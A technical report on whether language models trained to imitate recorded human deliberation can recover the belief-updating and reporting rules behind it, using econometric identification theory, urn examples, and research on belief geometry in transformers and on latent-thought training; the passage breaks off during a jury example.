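# Can imitating recorded human deliberation recover the belief dynamics behind it?

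## The question and the terms it needs

Some of the text that language models learn from records people thinking, such as a student talking through a problem, a jury arguing, or a committee working towards a vote. A model trained on such records can produce new ones that read much like them. The people in the records had beliefs that changed as evidence came in, but usually nobody wrote those beliefs down. Does a model that reproduces the words also capture how the beliefs changed? Could it, even with unlimited text? Econometricians faced the same difficulty with purchases and job changes long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

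### From evidence to words

A transcript records, in order, the words a person or group used while reasoning, along with any evidence the recorder kept. When evidence reaches a person, it changes their belief state, which is the set of probabilities they hold at that moment. The person knows these probabilities, but an observer does not. The person then speaks, and the words in the transcript depend on that belief state.

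The updating rule produces the next belief state from the current one and new evidence. Economists often call it a learning rule. It may be partly random, since the same news can change the same person's beliefs differently on different days. The reporting rule gives the probability of each utterance or choice for a given belief state. A cautious speaker and a blunt one may hold the same belief but talk differently because their reporting rules differ.

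As a numerical example, urn A holds 70% red balls and 30% white, and urn B holds 30% red and 70% white. Someone picks one of the urns at even odds and hides which. A person then watches balls being drawn from it one at a time, with replacement, and says "I lean A" or "I lean B". This setup is standard. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people to guess which of two urns a ball had come from.

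A red ball is 7/3 times as likely to come from A as from B. For a Bayesian, someone who updates exactly as probability theory prescribes, each red draw therefore multiplies the odds of A by 7/3 and each white draw divides them by 7/3. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are easier to work with because a red draw adds ln(7/3) = 0.847 and a white draw subtracts it. Only the net number of red draws (red minus white) matters. One net red draw takes a Bayesian from 50% to 70% for A, and two take the odds to 49 to 9, or 84%.

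Real people need not be Bayesians, so the example has a parameter c for responsiveness to evidence:

log-odds of A = c × 0.847 × (net red draws)

At c = 1 the person is a Bayesian. Below 1 the person moves too little, above 1 too much, and at c = 0 not at all. A parameter k then sets how sharply words follow belief:

chance of saying "I lean A" = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log-odds))

This is the logistic function of k × log-odds. At k = 0, a person says "I lean A" half the time, whatever they believe. At k = 1, a person who gives A a 70% chance says it 70% of the time. At very large k, the person almost always says it when they think A is more likely than not.

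| Net red draws | Belief in A, c = 1 | Belief in A, c = 0.5 | Chance of "I lean A", c = 1 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% | over 99.9% |

So c is part of the updating rule and k is part of the reporting rule, but a change in one can offset the effect of a change in the other on the words.

A single number for responsiveness is a simplification, because how far people over- or underreact depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants one card from one of two decks, asked how likely each deck was, and varied how lopsided the decks were. Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but when the more common suit made up less than three-fifths of a deck, people moved too far on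 average. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. With stronger evidence they moved too little, as most earlier laboratory studies had also found. In the urn example, the average person should therefore have a c below 1 when the urns are 70/30 and near 2 when they are almost alike. Using the c measured on the 70/30 urns for the nearly identical ones would wrongly predict that people move too little.

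### What recovering the dynamics would mean

Imitation means training a model to assign transcripts the same probabilities they have in the data, usually by predicting the next word. A perfect imitator of the urn transcripts would produce "I lean A" after two net red draws exactly as often as people do.

Recovering belief dynamics means predicting how a person's belief changes under evidence that the transcripts do not contain, which takes more than producing plausible next words. Suppose the net count in the recorded sessions never exceeded two. Recovering the dynamics would then include predicting what the person would believe after six red balls in a row, or after hearing that the assistant had been peeking into the urn and picking out red balls on purpose. Economists want the same from their own models. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes the standard practice as inferring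 decision processes from observed choices and then using them to predict behaviour in other settings.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a recent benchmark for language models, draws a similar distinction between belief states, which are snapshots, and belief dynamics, which are the changes that follow new evidence. The researchers interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. They represent a belief as a stance from 1 to 10 plus a set of weights on the person's reasons. An update operator takes that belief and a piece of evidence and produces the next belief, so it is an updating rule in the sense above. One question asked how a person's opinion of cameras would change if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after problems. The researchers measured human consistency by how well people's answers matched when they were asked again two weeks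 later. The best models came within 7 to 9 points of that consistency at inferring what a person currently thought, but did markedly worse at predicting the change. The benchmark's beliefs are self-reports, so they also come through a reporting rule. Still, the result gives reason not to treat accurate inference of current beliefs as evidence of a good updating rule.

### Identification and estimation

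A model can fail to recover the updating rule because it had too little data, or because no amount of that kind of data would have been enough. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated these causes by splitting inference into two steps. The analyst first infers the probability distribution from the observations, then infers from that distribution the behaviour that generated it. The identification problem arises only in the second step. To study it, Koopmans assumed that the analyst knows the distribution exactly, which no finite sample allows.

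Imitation uses observed transcripts to estimate the distribution they come from, and it may do this very well. The updating rule must still be inferred from that distribution, and lower error in next-word prediction is not enough by itself to identify it.

Koopmans's own illustration is a market for a single good. Each year the observer sees one price and one quantity, the point where the demand and supply curves cross. Both curves shift at random for reasons the observer cannot see. A prankster who knows the true equations could add two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and present the mixture as the demand equation, then present another mixture as the supply equation. If the slopes still have the right signs, no amount of data will expose him, because every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the fake ones.

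If the good is a crop, and rain affects supply but does not appear in the demand equation, then mixing the supply equation into the demand equation adds a rain term that does not belong there. The data therefore determine the demand curve, but they still do not determine the supply curve.

Two models are observationally equivalent when they give the observed data the same distribution, as the true market and the prankster's do. A rule or parameter is identified when the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely, even if learning that distribution would take unlimited data. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word, Lewbel (2018) points out that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. He also notes that it logically comes before estimation, because nobody can hope to find an estimator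 that converges to the true value of an unidentified parameter as the data grow.

Partial identification lies between the extremes, with the data narrowing a quantity to a set of possible values rather than a single value. If an observer somehow knew that a speaker's k was very large and heard "I lean A", the observer could conclude only that the speaker's belief in A was between 50% and 100%.

More transcripts reduce sampling error, but they don't help with the prankster. Suppose people with c = 1 and k = 1 have all seen two net red draws. In the long run, 84% of them say "I lean A". The share could easily be 70% or 95% in a sample of 20, but in a sample of 2,000 it will rarely be more than two points from 84%.

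Economists have long had to infer hidden states from recorded choices. Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, describe some classic cases. In a 1984 model by Miller, the recorded choice is a worker's occupation, and the hidden state is the worker's belief about how well each occupation suits them. In a 1986 model by Pakes, the recorded choice is whether a firm renews a patent each year, and the hidden state is the profit it expects from the patent. Rust's 1987 model of how Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager, decided when to replace engines had no lasting hidden state, but Hu and Shum suggest a few that could be added, such as Zurcher's health. They split such processes into the probability of a choice given the current state and the transition from one state to the next, which correspond closely to the reporting rule and the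 updating rule. They prove that under certain conditions a few periods of data identify both. Models of people who learn are now common in the economics of labour, education, health and marketing, but Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2024), in *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning*, observe that researchers often estimate these models while much about their identification remains unknown.

### Differences between people

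So far everyone at the urn has had the same c and k. Unobserved heterogeneity means lasting, unrecorded differences between people that affect what they say. A convenient way to model this is to assume a finite number of types, each a group of people who share the same updating and reporting rules. For example, a sluggish type might have c = 0.5 and an excitable type c = 1.5. Bunting and colleagues also distinguish the lasting facts a worker already knows about their own ability from those the worker has yet to discover. Both are unobserved to a researcher who sees neither, but the worker has only the second kind left to learn.

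Words are also a coarse signal of belief. Imagine a room where everyone is at 50%, and another where half the people are at 84% for A and half at 16%. With k = 1, about half the people in each room say "I lean A", so we can't tell the rooms apart by tallying the answers. Invertibility rules this out by requiring that different distributions of the hidden state always produce different distributions of the observed signal. This requirement is hard to meet when beliefs can take many values and the speaker has only two phrases to choose from. Bunting and colleagues expect it to fail in their own setting because there are more possible beliefs than choices.

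One remedy is to add a second noisy measurement of the same belief state, such as the speaker's gaze, response time or stated probability. If the people in the two rooms also wrote down a number from 0 to 100, the rooms would look very different. Manski came to favour stated probabilities after concluding that choices alone were not enough to study decisions under partial information. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and gets nothing if the other refuses. A proposer may offer half because they care about fairness, or because they are selfish and expect a lower offer to be refused. Four of the six combinations of motive and expectation Manski considers lead to an even split.

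### Evidence on and off the record

In the urn example so far, the observer knows every draw. That evidence is on the record, meaning that the transcript shows what the speaker saw and when. Evidence is off the record if it reached only the speaker, such as a remembered case, a conversation in the corridor, or an expression on a colleague's face. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, participants announced their guesses in turn, and each had seen a draw that the others had not. A list of the announcements would leave out these private draws, which also influenced the guesses.

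The difference strongly affects what we can infer. Suppose the record shows two red balls, after which the person says "I lean B". With c = 1 and k = 1, a Bayesian would say this 16% of the time, so a few such cases are unremarkable, but a long run of them would suggest a strange updating rule. However, the person may have seen four white balls before the recording began. The net count is then minus two, and a Bayesian would say "I lean B" 84% of the time. If analysts can assume any unseen draws they like, they can reconcile nearly any statement with Bayesian updating.

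*Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) turned that suspicion into a formal result about laboratory data. Unless we restrict what participants believe about an experiment's design, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. In the urn example, a participant who distrusts the instructions and treats the urns as 60/40 will add ln(1.5) = 0.405 to their log-odds per red ball instead of 0.847. The experimenter will estimate c at about 0.48 and conclude that the participant updates sluggishly, even though the participant is applying Bayes' rule correctly to a different pair of urns.

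Additional assumptions can rule out some of the belief histories that would otherwise explain people's choices. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) derives testable restrictions from the choices of several people whose beliefs are systematically related, so the analyst can no longer invent a separate private history for each person. In Bunting and colleagues' work, if workers learn about their abilities only through outcomes and choices in the data, the model is identified without assumptions about the shape of the distributions. If workers also have lasting knowledge about themselves that the researcher lacks, the main proof relies on normal distributions for the part they have yet to learn and for temporary shocks.

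Outside the laboratory, people usually have evidence that isn't on the record. When Augenblick and colleagues moved from card decks to sports betting, they could no longer compute the correct belief, because bettors might know about an injury that the score did not reflect. They instead tested whether the total squared movement of beliefs equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty, as it must for Bayesian beliefs whatever the evidence. More movement than that indicates overreaction. The test doesn't require a record of the evidence, but it does require a record of the beliefs. Betting prices provide at least a rough one, but conversation transcripts seldom contain anything comparable.

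## What a perfect imitator of text learns

When nobody has recorded the beliefs, training can score a model only on what was recorded, mostly words. How this score works sets a firm limit on what the model can learn by imitation.

### The training score

At each position in a transcript, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.07 if that probability was 93%, and 2.7 if it was 7%. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the transcript's probability. Training on one token at a time therefore fits the distribution of whole transcripts.

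Let p(w) be the true probability of transcript w and q(w) the model's. The average loss, known as the cross-entropy, is

average loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

with the sum running over all possible transcripts. Subtracting and adding Σ p(w) ln p(w) splits it in two:

average loss = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

The first term is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

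In the urn example, a speaker with c = 1 and k = 3 who has seen one red ball says "I lean A" 92.7% of the time. The lowest possible average loss on that statement is 0.261, even for a model given the speaker's exact belief, because the choice of words is partly random. A model that puts the chance of "I lean A" at 80% averages 0.324, and the extra 0.063 is the divergence.

This formula doesn't include beliefs. A second speaker with c = 0.5 and k = 6 moves half as far on each ball, but their words follow belief twice as sharply. After one red ball, the first speaker believes A at 70% and the second at 60%, yet both say "I lean A" 93% of the time. They match at every other count too, so a model built on either speaker fits the transcripts of both perfectly. Any two hidden-state models that give transcripts the same distribution get equal losses, however much data there is.

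Real training only gets close to the minimum loss, but that is enough to produce convincing text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a model approximately minimises the loss, no recurrent neural network of limited size can distinguish its output from the training data by examining a window of text. Such a test still could not tell the two urn speakers apart, because it examines only text.

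The loss also does not constrain what a model produces after a beginning that never occurs in the data. Such a beginning has probability zero and adds nothing to the average loss, so models with perfect test loss can behave differently after it, as *Position* (2024) points out. For example, if no recorded session went beyond two net red draws, a perfect score does not determine what a model will produce after six. The model may still extrapolate sensibly because of its architecture or training process.

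### Two beliefs with one name

Researchers who study the insides of language models also use the term "belief state", but they mean the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states of the process producing the text, given the text so far. To avoid confusion, we will call these probabilities the "predictor's belief".

Suppose first that the transcript records the draws. After one red ball, the correct probability of urn A is 70%, so the next ball will be red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. A model needs that 70%, or something equivalent, to predict the next ball well, even when the speaker is the sluggish one, who gives urn A a probability of only 60%. So finding 70% inside the network would not tell a researcher what the speaker believed.

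If the transcript leaves out the draws and contains only the words "I lean A", the predictor must also infer the colour of the ball, which the speaker saw. The statement raises the probability of red from 50% to 93%, which makes urn A 67% likely.

| | Speaker with c = 1, k = 3 | Speaker with c = 0.5, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief in A after a red ball | 70% | 60% |
| Chance of "I lean A" after a red ball | 93% | 93% |
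| Predictor's probability that an unrecorded ball was red, after "I lean A" | 93% | 93% |
| Predictor's probability of urn A at that point | 67% | 67% |
| Chance of "I lean A" again after one more unrecorded ball | 74% | 74% |

Only the first row differs between the speakers, and a perfect predictor never needs it.

### Belief geometry in transformers

There is good evidence that trained networks carry the predictor's belief. The early experiments used hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. If η lists the current probabilities of the hidden states, and the matrix T(x) gives the chance of each move accompanied by token x, then after x appears

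new η = η T(x), rescaled to sum to one.

This is Bayes' rule applied to the process that writes the text.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on such sequences. One process had three hidden states, so each predictor's belief was a point in a triangle whose corners represented certainty about one state. The correct beliefs formed a fractal in the triangle. The researchers recorded the network's activations (64 numbers for each position in a text) and fitted a linear map from them to the correct beliefs. The mapped points formed the same fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

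A second process emitted two random bits followed by a third bit that depended on both. An observer of this process could hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next token but different ones further ahead. Distances between the beliefs read from the network's activations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They followed differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information that was unnecessary for predicting the next token but necessary for predicting later ones.

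Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest one. The smallest model suits prediction but is little use for finding out what a speaker believes. For the unrecorded urn, its hidden state only needs to include which urn it is and the net number of red draws. The text is the same whether the speaker's credence after one net red draw is 70% or 60%, so the smallest model leaves that credence out.

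The 2024 experiments showed that the beliefs were present in the network, but not how the network computed them. Exact Bayesian updating processes tokens one by one, starting each time from the previous belief, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism processes earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a small transformer did instead. Its attention layer started from the long-run average probabilities and added a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. The corrections shrank with distance, in one example by 45% for each step back. This produced a different fractal from the correct one, which the next layer adjusted to nearly the right shape. So a network can arrive at roughly the correct beliefs without performing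 the sequence of updates that defines them. Likewise, a network whose output matches a person's words need not follow the same internal steps as the person.

Later work moved to larger models and more natural text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ready-made language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps recovered the predictor's belief from the models' activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different belief, the models' predictions moved to match it. This suggests that the models use the encoded belief, but the edit also changes the part of the belief that directly gives next-token probabilities, and that part alone could account for the shift. For one family of processes, beliefs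 and next-token probabilities are exact linear functions of each other, so linear maps cannot be used to determine which of them a model represents.

The signal is fainter in ordinary prose. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while a hidden influence pushed it in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The influence kept each direction for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring one. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the predictor's belief with an R² of 0.49. The map identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. A control network trained on text where the influence could jump to any other direction reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current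 direction, and only about 0.08 from having learned how one direction follows another.

A network's own biases also affect how it represents what it tracks. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take only 10. The transformers used about 10. When the researchers linked the processes, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, the networks still began with separate beliefs and added dimensions only later in training. So if a network trained on committee minutes represents "the economy" and "the chairman's mood" separately, that may reflect the network's bias and be little evidence of how the members think.

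In all these experiments, the researchers had built the generating process or knew its equations, so they could calculate the belief a correct predictor would hold and fit their maps to it. None of the experiments involved a human speaker. With human transcripts, the maps would have to be fit to what each speaker believed at each moment, which the transcripts don't record.

### Recovering concepts from next-word prediction

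Without experimenters who know the answer, mathematics can sometimes show that a network's activations must contain it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, and show that under certain assumptions

representation of the context ≈ A × (log-probabilities of the concepts given the context) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Next-word prediction would then recover concept probabilities up to a linear map.

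The theorem assumes that the model has converged to the true next-token probabilities, that the concepts take discrete values, and that the next token depends on the context only through the concepts. The vocabulary must also be varied enough for differences between tokens to span every direction of the representation. Two further conditions limit how much switching between these tokens can change the probabilities of the concepts. Finally, the context and next token together must almost determine the concepts, which is the most demanding assumption for this report's purposes.

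The urn speakers violate that last assumption. Suppose both kinds are equally common and the concept is which kind is talking. They talk identically, so each kind remains 50% likely however long the transcript is. The theorem allows for some information loss between concepts and text, but its clean conclusion holds only as that loss approaches zero.

The variety condition matters too. *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample with three tokens and a two-number representation. The first number adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. A second model can distort that number with a wavy function and still produce exactly the same next-token probabilities. A linear map that reads a concept from the first number in one model could fail completely in the other. Nearly matching the distribution doesn't guarantee similar representations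 either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with a small KL divergence between them and highly dissimilar representations.

Even the linear map can lose information. The matrix A has a column for every combination of concept values, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations. The largest model that Balcells and colleagues tested has only 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, so in general such a map can't be reversed. Even when all the assumptions hold, the recovered quantity is a predictor's belief. If the concept is "the speaker is confident", it measures how strongly the text indicates confidence rather than how confident the speaker was.

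### Filling in the unwritten thoughts

If the text leaves out the thinking, a model could try to supply it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats each passage as the product of an unwritten thought, which it represents as text. One language model learns both to propose thoughts that might lie behind a given passage and to produce a thought and then the passage from the earlier text. A coin flip decides whether the thought or the passage comes first in each training example.

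Web pages do not include their authors' thoughts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, invent them for 480 million tokens of mathematical text. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model scored 5.7% after training repeatedly on the raw text, 11.2% after the same amount of training on fresh text, 19.4% with paraphrases that added reasoning, and 25.4% with the invented thoughts.

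The researchers also let a model improve its own thoughts, using a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses. The loop began with a small batch of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. In each round, the current model proposed four thoughts for a passage and gave each one the weight

weight = p(Z) × p(X given Z) / q(Z given X)

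A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible in itself and makes the passage likely. Dividing by q, the probability that the model proposes the thought, corrects for the model proposing some thoughts more often than others. The researchers picked one thought at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and trained the next model on the results. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task before testing. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell over the rounds when the models were given only a few worked examples, but stayed above the raw-text baselines.

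In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for software. For about 300,000 code repositories, they had a language model simulate a team of programmers planning the project and writing it file by file. They replaced the simulated files with the real ones, then refined the simulated programmers' thoughts step by step, keeping a new version whenever it made the real code more likely. An 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on the result solved 37.2% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, against 34.8% for one trained on the raw code and 36.6% for one trained on unrefined thoughts. But on a benchmark of skills for software and research agents, the model trained on refined thoughts averaged 29.7%, slightly below the 30.1% for the one trained on unrefined thoughts.

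These scores show that invented thoughts are useful for training, but neither project tested whether they resemble what the authors actually thought. Ruan and colleagues describe their GPT-4o-mini thoughts as "a proxy for human ground-truth thoughts". In the software project, the simulated planner saw the whole finished repository before making its plan, and every file appeared in its final form the first time it was written. The real programmers had no such foresight and presumably wrote some code that they later threw away.

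Searching for the thought that makes the words most likely can also mislead, because it ignores how common each thought is. Suppose our first urn speaker sees two unrecorded balls, and says "I lean A" 99% of the time after two reds, 50% of the time after one of each, and almost never after two whites. Given "I lean A", the search would always return "both balls were red". But mixed pairs are common, so 42% of the people who say "I lean A" saw one of each, and the search would be wrong about them.

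Zeng and colleagues used this kind of search, because they judged a thought only by how likely it made the code. The other project also weights each thought by its prior plausibility, p(Z). With the correct prior and enough proposals, this weighting would produce two-red thoughts 58% of the time and mixed ones 42%. Those proportions would be right on average, but the sampled thought would still often be wrong for a particular person.

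The text does not fully determine the correct prior either. "I'm 70% sure it's A" fits the first speaker and "I'm 60% sure it's A" fits the second, but both explain the words equally well. If GPT-4o-mini tends to write one of these when it starts the loop, later rounds can keep writing it without lowering the likelihood.

### Hidden variables that do nothing

Giving a model an explicit hidden variable does not guarantee that it will use it. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, took language models that could solve a problem in several ways and tried to split each one into two parts. One part would pick a strategy z for problem x, and the other would write the solution y using that strategy. They first tried standard variational training, which also trains a helper q to guess z from the problem and its solution. The loss for one example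 is

loss = −ln p(y given x) + KL[ q(z given x, y) ‖ p(z given x, y) ]

If the second part ignores z and writes exactly as the original model did, the first term is, on average, as low as it can be. The solution then carries no information about z, so the helper can predict z from the problem alone, and the second term is zero. The loss is therefore at its minimum even though z has no effect on the text. Training also starts close to this minimum, because the original model already writes good answers without z.

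Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments supported this. They used six kinds of task, each with three known strategies. For example, four numbers can be added from left to right, from right to left, or in pairs. Linear probes could read the strategy from the original model's activations. Standard training kept the solutions valid but left z unused or unrelated to the strategy.

Their changed objective puts more weight on tokens the original model predicts poorly, since those are often where strategies diverge. It also measures the loss relative to the original model's and reduces the penalty for putting information into z. With these changes, z came to represent strategies. Reusing a value of z from one problem on another of the same kind tended to produce the same strategy, and the solutions remained valid. Reversing the weights to favour easy tokens weakened the match between z and the known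 strategies.

Models trained with either the original or the changed objective can reproduce the solutions well, so good imitation alone would not have revealed which hidden variable was meaningful. The researchers could tell because they had strategy labels, which they withheld from training and used only for checking. Even if z sorted the solutions perfectly by strategy, it would not identify which group was "left to right".

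Belief is harder to recover than strategy in this respect. The solution "3 + 7 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12" shows that the sum runs from left to right, and Altabaa and Lafferty's recovery theorem assumes that the finished solution reveals the strategy in this way. The transcript does not show whether the urn speaker's belief is 70% or 60%. An objective that forced a hidden variable to carry more information about the words could make that variable track the colour of an unrecorded ball, but it would not favour one speaker's belief over the other's.

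## Different minds that produce the same words

The urn speakers in the last section gave urn A probabilities of 70% and 60% but talked alike. Beliefs can differ much more than that and still produce the same words. One reason is how sharply people speak. Another is that preferences can be mistaken for beliefs, since someone who dreads a particular mistake can sound like someone who merely thinks it likely.

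### Responsiveness against expressiveness

In the urn example, the log-odds of saying "I lean A" are

k × c × 0.847 × (net red draws)

Here c and k appear only as a product, which is why those two speakers matched. The product is 1 for every speaker in this table, so they all talk alike too:

| c | k | Belief in A after 2 net red | Chance of "I lean A" after 2 | Belief in A after 6 net red | Chance of "I lean A" after 6 |
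|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 54% | 84% | 62% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 99.4% | 84% | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

With unlimited transcripts, an analyst could work out the product ck exactly. After two net red draws, the log-odds of the statement are 1.69, and dividing by 2 × 0.847 gives ck = 1. The transcripts give no further information about c. An analyst who assumes that people are Bayesian will conclude that k is 1, while one who assumes that k is 2 will conclude that people move half as far as they should. For any given transcript, the two analysts' models assign the same probability.

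The product does not even determine the direction in which people update. Someone with c = −1 and k = −1 takes every red ball as evidence for urn B, then says the opposite of what they think. After two net red draws, this person gives urn A a 16% probability but says "I lean A" 84% of the time. Most analysts would rule such a person out by making the reasonable assumption that people roughly mean what they say, but that assumption does not come from the transcripts.

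The same ambiguity arises in any model of a speaker, with or without a logistic curve. We can relabel the model's beliefs while keeping their order, so that 84% becomes 70%, 93% becomes 78%, and so on. If the new updating rule moves between the relabelled beliefs as the old one moved between the originals, and the new reporting rule attaches the same words to them, the distribution of transcripts stays the same. A richer vocabulary doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "fairly sure" can mean 84% to one speaker and 70% to another. Telling the models apart requires an assumption or a measurement that connects belief to something besides the words, such as a bet.

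### Priors, likelihoods and losses

Researchers who study perception have the same trouble with one more moving part. In their standard model, an observer has a prior, which gives the probability of each possible stimulus before sensing anything, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the sensory signal under each stimulus. A loss function gives the cost of each possible error, and the observer picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, explain why behaviour alone cannot separate these parts. Apart from a constant factor,

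expected loss of an answer = Σ prior(s) × likelihood(s) × loss(answer, s)

with the sum running over every possible stimulus s. Multiply the prior by a function φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s). If the product φ₁(s) × φ₂(s) × φ₃(s) is the same for every s, the expected losses of all answers change by the same factor, and the observer gives the same answer as before.

In the urn example, an even-handed guesser starts at 50% for urn A and considers both errors equally bad. A worried guesser starts at 25% for A but considers missing urn A three times as bad as missing urn B. After one red ball, the even-handed guesser believes A at 70% and the worried one at 44%, yet both guess A. For the worried guesser, the expected loss is 0.4375 × 3 = 1.31 for saying B and 0.5625 × 1 = 0.56 for saying A. This ratio of 7 to 3 is the same as the even-handed guesser's, and the two ratios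 stay equal whatever balls are drawn next. The difference in priors is offset by the difference in losses. The likelihood cannot also vary in this example, because each urn's chances of red and white must add up to one.

Analysts can limit such trade-offs. Acerbi and colleagues mention theories of sensory noise, which restrict the likelihood, and payment schemes, which may lead people to adopt a particular loss function. Further measurements, in separate experiments or under new conditions, can also help. Acerbi and colleagues simulated a task in which people reproduce time intervals, to see which designs would recover the prior. In one design, the estimates of sensory noise and of noise in the hand movement traded off against each other, and both missed the true values.

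Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, are more optimistic. They consider tasks in which a person sees, say, a tilted bar and reproduces its angle. An analyst can infer how precisely the person senses each angle from the overlap between responses to neighbouring angles, whatever loss the person is minimising. If the analyst also knows the loss, they can infer the prior from the average error at each angle.

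If the loss is unknown, and every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise, some of the confusion remains. Suppose the loss is the size of the error raised to a power p. Then an observer with prior₁ and power p₁ is indistinguishable from one with power p₂ and

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the observer senses each angle. Say a person can tell apart angles near the vertical twice as finely as diagonal ones, which makes J four times as high there. An observer with a flat prior and p = 2 will then respond like one with p = 4 who thinks vertical bars are twice as common as diagonal ones.

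Experimenters can tell these combinations of prior and loss apart by showing some bars for longer than others. A longer look reduces the noise, and different combinations predict different changes in the average errors. Hahn and colleagues prove that two noise levels are enough for almost all models in their class. The experimenter does not need to know how large the noise is, only that the levels differ and are small.

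They checked this on an older experiment that displayed bars for between 20 milliseconds and a second. With 2,000 trials from a single display time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst values of p usually differed by less than 5. When the same number of trials came from two very different display times, the gap could exceed 20. A high power such as p = 8 fit the full data, about 10,000 trials, better than the squared error that researchers often assume. The best-fitting prior was nearly flat, which matched the angles people had seen.

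One exception is a popular model of how people judge durations, in which sensory noise grows in proportion to the duration and the prior is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Testing more noise levels never separates the prior from the loss in this model. In a simulation, the researchers separated them by having the observer first adapt to a different distribution of durations.

The result depends mainly on two conditions. The noise must vary, and the loss must depend only on the size of the error, not on which stimulus was present. The function φ₃(s) in the earlier argument generally violates the second condition. If the theory allowed such losses, varying the noise would not help, because the argument applies to each sensory signal separately, however noisy. In the urn example, the second condition would make both errors equally bad, so a guesser who started at 25% would say B after one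 red ball, revealing their different starting belief.

Hahn and colleagues also assume that people are Bayesian, and say their framework does not apply to models with discrete hidden variables. Their theorem therefore does not cover a jury, both because guilt is discrete and because most people would think it worse to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit a guilty one.

### Beliefs against preferences

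A juror who says "convict" at a belief of 0.8, with a threshold of 0.8, looks just like one who says it at 0.6 with a threshold of 0.6. The threshold reflects how much worse a juror considers one error than the other. Convicting minimises expected harm when

(1 − belief) × harm of a wrongful conviction < belief × harm of a wrongful acquittal

so a threshold of 80% means that a wrongful conviction is four times as bad, and a threshold of 60% that it is one and a half times as bad.

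The match can last through a whole trial. Ann and Ben are both Bayesian, but Ben starts with a lower belief that the defendant is guilty. Cara starts with the same belief as Ann but responds weakly to evidence. Each convicts once their belief in guilt reaches their own threshold. The last three columns give their beliefs after evidence that should multiply the odds of guilt by 2, 4 or 8.

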